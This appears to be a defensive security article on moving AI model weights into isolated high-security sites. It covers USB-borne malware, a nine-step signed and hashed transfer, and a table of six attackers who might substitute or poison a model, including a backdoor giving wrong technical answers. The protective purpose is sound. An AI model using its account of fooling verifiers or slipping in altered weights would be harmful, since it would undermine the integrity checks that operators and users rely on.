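The best-known attack on an isolated site is Stuxnet, the malware that allegedly attacked Iranian nuclear centrifuges. RAND cites Yahoo News reports that the attackers set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant at Natanz. He allegedly plugged a USB device into either the control systems or an engineer's computer. The attackers had already compromised five of the plant's suppliers.

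If this account is right, a rule against unknown visitors or stray drives would not have been enough. The mechanic had permission to be there, and an engineer's infected computer could have passed the malware on through an approved drive.

RAND describes a less elaborate attack, in which malware called Agent.btz got into the US Department of Defense in 2008 from a USB device that someone found in a car park on a base in the Middle East. The security company ESET identified 17 sets of malware tools that attackers had used over 15 years to reach air-gapped networks through USB devices. Almost half exploited a software flaw to run as soon as someone plugged the device in. NIST's advice to disable Autorun, the feature that starts programs from a newly connected drive, would not stop these tools.

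Staff also break air gaps themselves. One expert told RAND that unintended communications occurred about 300 times a year on classified US networks. An attacker can disrupt an important service in the hope that engineers will connect an outside device to repair it. At SL5, RAND would forbid such a connection even to fix a critical fault. A site therefore needs approved diagnostic equipment inside before a fault occurs.

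Stuxnet and Agent.btz were programs, whereas a file of weights in a safe format only supplies numbers to a program already on the machine. Malware and substitution of the weights are therefore separate dangers, but malware can hide a substitution by infecting the machine that checks the model and making it report a match.

### A transfer in nine steps

Suppose a developer is sending a model the size of Kimi K3 to a customer's isolated site. The team that tested the model has already recorded its root hash, the single value that identifies all the model's files, on a machine that takes no part in exports. The site already has the developer's public key. A transfer could then work like this:

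1. Two authorised people approve the export, and a dedicated machine copies the model from storage. The developer gets a record of the copy, and no employee can make one alone.
2. The developer signs the manifest with a key held in a hardware device. This lets the site distinguish the developer's models from anyone else's.
3. The exporting machine encrypts the files with a key made for this delivery, which the developer sends separately. Anyone who steals the drive can't read the weights.
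4. Staff write the encrypted files to a drive that the organisation owns and has registered by serial number. The site can refuse other drives, and its logs will show which drive brought in which model.
5. Two couriers carry the drive in a locked, sealed container and sign for it at each handover. An attacker has less chance to reach the drive, and a broken seal can reveal an attempt.
6. At the site, staff connect the drive to a separate machine in a staging area, set it to read-only, decrypt the files and scan them. This can catch known malware before it reaches the machines that run the model.
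7. A trusted machine inside the site checks the signature, hashes every file and compares the root hash with the value that the testing team sent by another route. A match shows that this is the model the team tested.
8. Two people at the site approve the addition of that root hash to the list of models the site may run. One insider can't add a different model.
9. The server copies the model to read-only storage and checks it against the list again as it loads. This catches a swap made after the earlier check.

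At the speed Dhekne measured, hashing the model once takes about 80 minutes, so the checks in steps 7 and 9 would take about two hours and 40 minutes in total. That delay is small compared with the time needed to arrange couriers. The server can avoid some of it by checking each block as it reads it.

The developer signs the model before encrypting it because the site has to check the model again after decrypting it. A signature on the encrypted data alone would show that the package had arrived intact, but the server could not use it to check the decrypted files when loading them. The developer can also sign the encrypted package, so that the staging machine can reject a swapped package before decrypting it.

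Encryption does not replace either signature. Ordinary disk encryption hides data but doesn't detect changes to it. An attacker without the key can scramble some of the weights, though they can't choose the new values. Someone who has the key can encrypt a different model in its place.

### The drive and the staging machine

NIST advises organisations to reformat a drive before using it in a different environment. This removes old files but does not repair firmware that someone has reprogrammed. A safer rule is to use each drive on only one route. NIST's suggested labels, which state who may use a drive and on which network, would help staff follow that rule.

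The site should register the drives only on the staging machine. Its other machines then don't need to accept drives from outside, and an unauthorised drive with a copy of a registered serial number can reach only the staging area.

The staging machine is the first to read a drive that may be malicious. It also has to hold the weights unencrypted, because a scanner can't look for malware in encrypted files. Malware that took over the machine could alter the model after the scan. For each delivery, the machine should boot from read-only media, have no outside connection, and pass the files inward over a one-way link. The site should still assume that the machine might be compromised, so the signature and hash checks in step 7 run on another machine.

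Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data held in staging areas physically separate from internal systems. Automated tools screen it for content designed to attack AI models, such as poisoned training examples, and people review what the tools flag. This works well for the small text files that come with a model, because a reviewer can read a chat template and notice an added instruction. It helps little with the weights, because a reviewer can't read them and a backdoor in them wouldn't match any known malware.

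### The reference value and the two approvers

A SHA-256 root hash is 32 bytes long, or 64 characters in hexadecimal. The testing team can send it on paper with a different courier or read it out on a call that the site places to a known number. Between two SL5 sites, it can go over the encrypted network, since 32 bytes use almost none of the bandwidth. Staff can type it in, because a mistake would only produce a mismatch and make them check again.

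The hash must come from a different source than the model, as well as arriving by a different route. If staff post the hash separately but it comes from the exporting machine, an intruder on that machine can alter the model before the machine calculates the hash. The site then receives the altered model on the drive and a matching hash by post. The testing team therefore records the hash before the export begins.

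At the site, each approver should receive the value independently and enter it without seeing the other's entry. Two people looking at one screen provide little more protection than one person, because a single false value would deceive both. In its general security controls, NIST also suggests rotating these duties to make collusion harder. Thiergart and colleagues would require at least one of the two to be a custodian, someone at the highest of their five vetting levels.

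They suggest enforcing dual authorisation with software that requires several approvals or with split knowledge, in which each person holds part of a secret. To split one digit of a key, say 2, the organisation could give one person a randomly chosen digit, such as 7, and the other person 5. The two digits add up to 12, and the last digit of that sum is 2. Neither person can work out the key digit alone, because the other person's number could be any digit.

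Splitting the decryption key this way prevents one person from opening the delivery alone, but an insider could still substitute their own model without decrypting the developer's. The two approvals therefore have to apply to the list the server checks when it loads a model. For example, the server could accept a new list only if two authorised people have signed it with separate keys.

### Six attackers

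The table shows which steps would stop each attacker from getting an altered model to run. It leaves out encryption and malware scanning because neither can detect a substituted model. It applies only if the attacker has not compromised the machine that performs the final checks.

| Attacker | Drive registration and custody | Signature | Separate reference value | Two approvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
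| Someone who leaves a stray drive | Usually stop it | Stops it | Stops it | Not needed |
| A courier who swaps drives | Make it harder | Stops it, unless the model is an old signed one | Stops it | Not needed |
| An insider with an approved drive | No effect | Stops it, unless the model is an old signed one | Stops it, if the insider can't change the list | Prevent the insider from changing the list alone |
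| A thief of the signing key | Make it harder | No effect | Stops it | Not needed |
| An intruder on the exporting machine | No effect | No effect | Stops it, if the value was recorded elsewhere first | Not needed |
| Whoever poisoned the model earlier | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

An attacker who leaves a drive in the car park is unlikely to get a model loaded, because even if the drive imitates a registered one, the model on it has no valid signature. The likelier harm is malware that exploits a flaw in the computer's USB software, possibly before the allow-list takes effect. The device may also be disguised as a cable. RAND points out that a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip can give an attacker remote control of a computer, so an isolated site should supply its own cables too.

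The courier has more time and better information. During a long journey, they could imitate the registered drive and perhaps open the container without leaving a mark. They still can't sign an altered model, so a better plan is to replay an earlier delivery, which has a valid signature. The reference value exposes this. Each delivery also has a new encryption key, which won't decrypt the old package.

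An insider with an approved drive passes every check on the drive and its carrier. To run an altered model, they would also have to add its hash to the list, which requires a second approver. Theft is the greater danger, because the insider can carry weights out on the same drive. Encrypting deliveries doesn't help if the insider works with the decrypted model. For researchers who need unrestricted access to the weights, one option from RAND is an isolated room with USB and other external connections disabled, where security staff ensure that no storage device enters or leaves. Setting machines to read drives but never write to them would also stop the insider from copying weights onto a drive.

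Someone who steals the signing key can make an altered model look genuine, but still has to get it to the site, perhaps by bribing a courier. Staff at the site will accept the model if they check only its signature. Comparing the root hash as well will reveal that the testing team never approved the model for this delivery. Staff should immediately tell the developer if they find a valid signature on an unapproved model, because it may be the first sign that the key has been stolen.

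The intruder on the exporting machine can alter the model before it is sent for signing, without stealing the key or interfering with the journey. The developer then signs, encrypts and guards the altered version. Los Alamos's armed escort would have guarded such a model just as carefully as a genuine one. The change can be detected only by checking the model against a value recorded earlier on another machine.

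None of these steps protects against a model that was poisoned before it was tested. The testing team records the hash of the poisoned model, so every later comparison matches. Isolation can still limit the damage. ProjectDiscovery's backdoor fetched its instructions from a web address, which it could not reach across an air gap. But a backdoor that makes a model give wrong answers to certain technical questions would work just as well on an isolated machine, where users might have no other model to compare the answers with.

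### Which controls matter most

The separate reference value does the most to prevent substitution. It can stop five of the six attackers, including two that the signature doesn't. The two approvers matter because they protect the list that holds this value. The final check at loading also matters, because an approved hash has no effect if the server runs a model without checking the list.

Signatures remain useful because they are easier to organise. The site installs the developer's public key once and can then check every delivery, whereas someone has to send a new reference value separately for each model. Busy staff may start packing that value with the drive, which would defeat its purpose. Even then, the signature stops an outsider or courier from delivering a model of their own.

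Drive registration, scanning and a one-way staging area mainly limit malware, while encryption, custody and restrictions on copying mainly limit theft. Both sets of measures also protect the integrity checks indirectly, because malware could disable the verifier and a thief who obtains the weights can retrain them into a convincing substitute. If substitution is its main concern, an organisation with little money should begin with the signature and the reference value, which are cheap compared with guards and secure buildings.

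### When the cargo changes every day

A finished model suits this procedure because its hash stays the same. Training one model across several sites is much harder because the machines have to combine their gradients (the calculated changes to the weights), usually at every step. With 20-second steps, that is 4,320 exchanges a day.

Couriers are too slow for training that requires frequent exchanges between sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative alternative, reinforcement learning in which sites exchange gradients once a day on physical media. For a model with a trillion parameters, gradients stored at two bytes each would take up 2 terabytes per site. Sending them over a network within a day would require about 23 megabytes a second, 230 times a cap of 100 kilobytes a second. The draft acknowledges that its rules may make this kind of training infeasible. It leaves open whether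 network links between enclaves could be secure enough to replace the drives, even with several encryption devices in series.

Daily exchanges also weaken the protection against substitution. Nobody can test and approve a set of gradients in advance, because it doesn't exist until that day's training finishes. The receiving site can check that the sending site signed the gradients, but has no independent reference value to compare them with. An intruder on the sending machine, whom the nine-step procedure could stop, can now alter the gradients and have them signed. If the training is deterministic, an independent machine could repeat each day's work to produce that value, but this would roughly double the computation required.

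The approvers would also have far more to do. If four sites exchanged gradients through one of them, couriers would make six deliveries a day, or nearly 2,200 a year. People who approve that many routine deliveries may stop checking them closely. Software could do most of the checking, while two people approve its rules and investigate any failure. A secure network link would remove the need for couriers, but an intruder on the sending machine could send altered gradients over the link as easily as on a drive.
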